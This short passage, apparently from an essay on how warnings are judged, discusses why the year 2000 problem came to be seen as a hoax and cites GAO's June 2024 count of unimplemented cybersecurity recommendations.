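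Warnings are hardest to judge when people act on them. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the year 2000 problem had been a hoax. Some of the money spent preparing for it was surely wasted, since countries that spent far less also had few failures. But programmers had found and repaired real faults, and nobody can observe what would have happened without those repairs.

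Famous cases can't show how often officials wrongly ignore warnings. Congressional committees don't keep a log that would show this, but GAO keeps something like one for its own recommendations. In June 2024 it reported that agencies had not yet carried out 567, or about 35%, of the 1,610 public recommendations it had made on cybersecurity since 2010. Most of the 567 are dull, and some were recent, so the final share will probably be lower. Agencies have to reply to GAO's recommendations, and its staff follow up every year, advantages that L0pht lacked.
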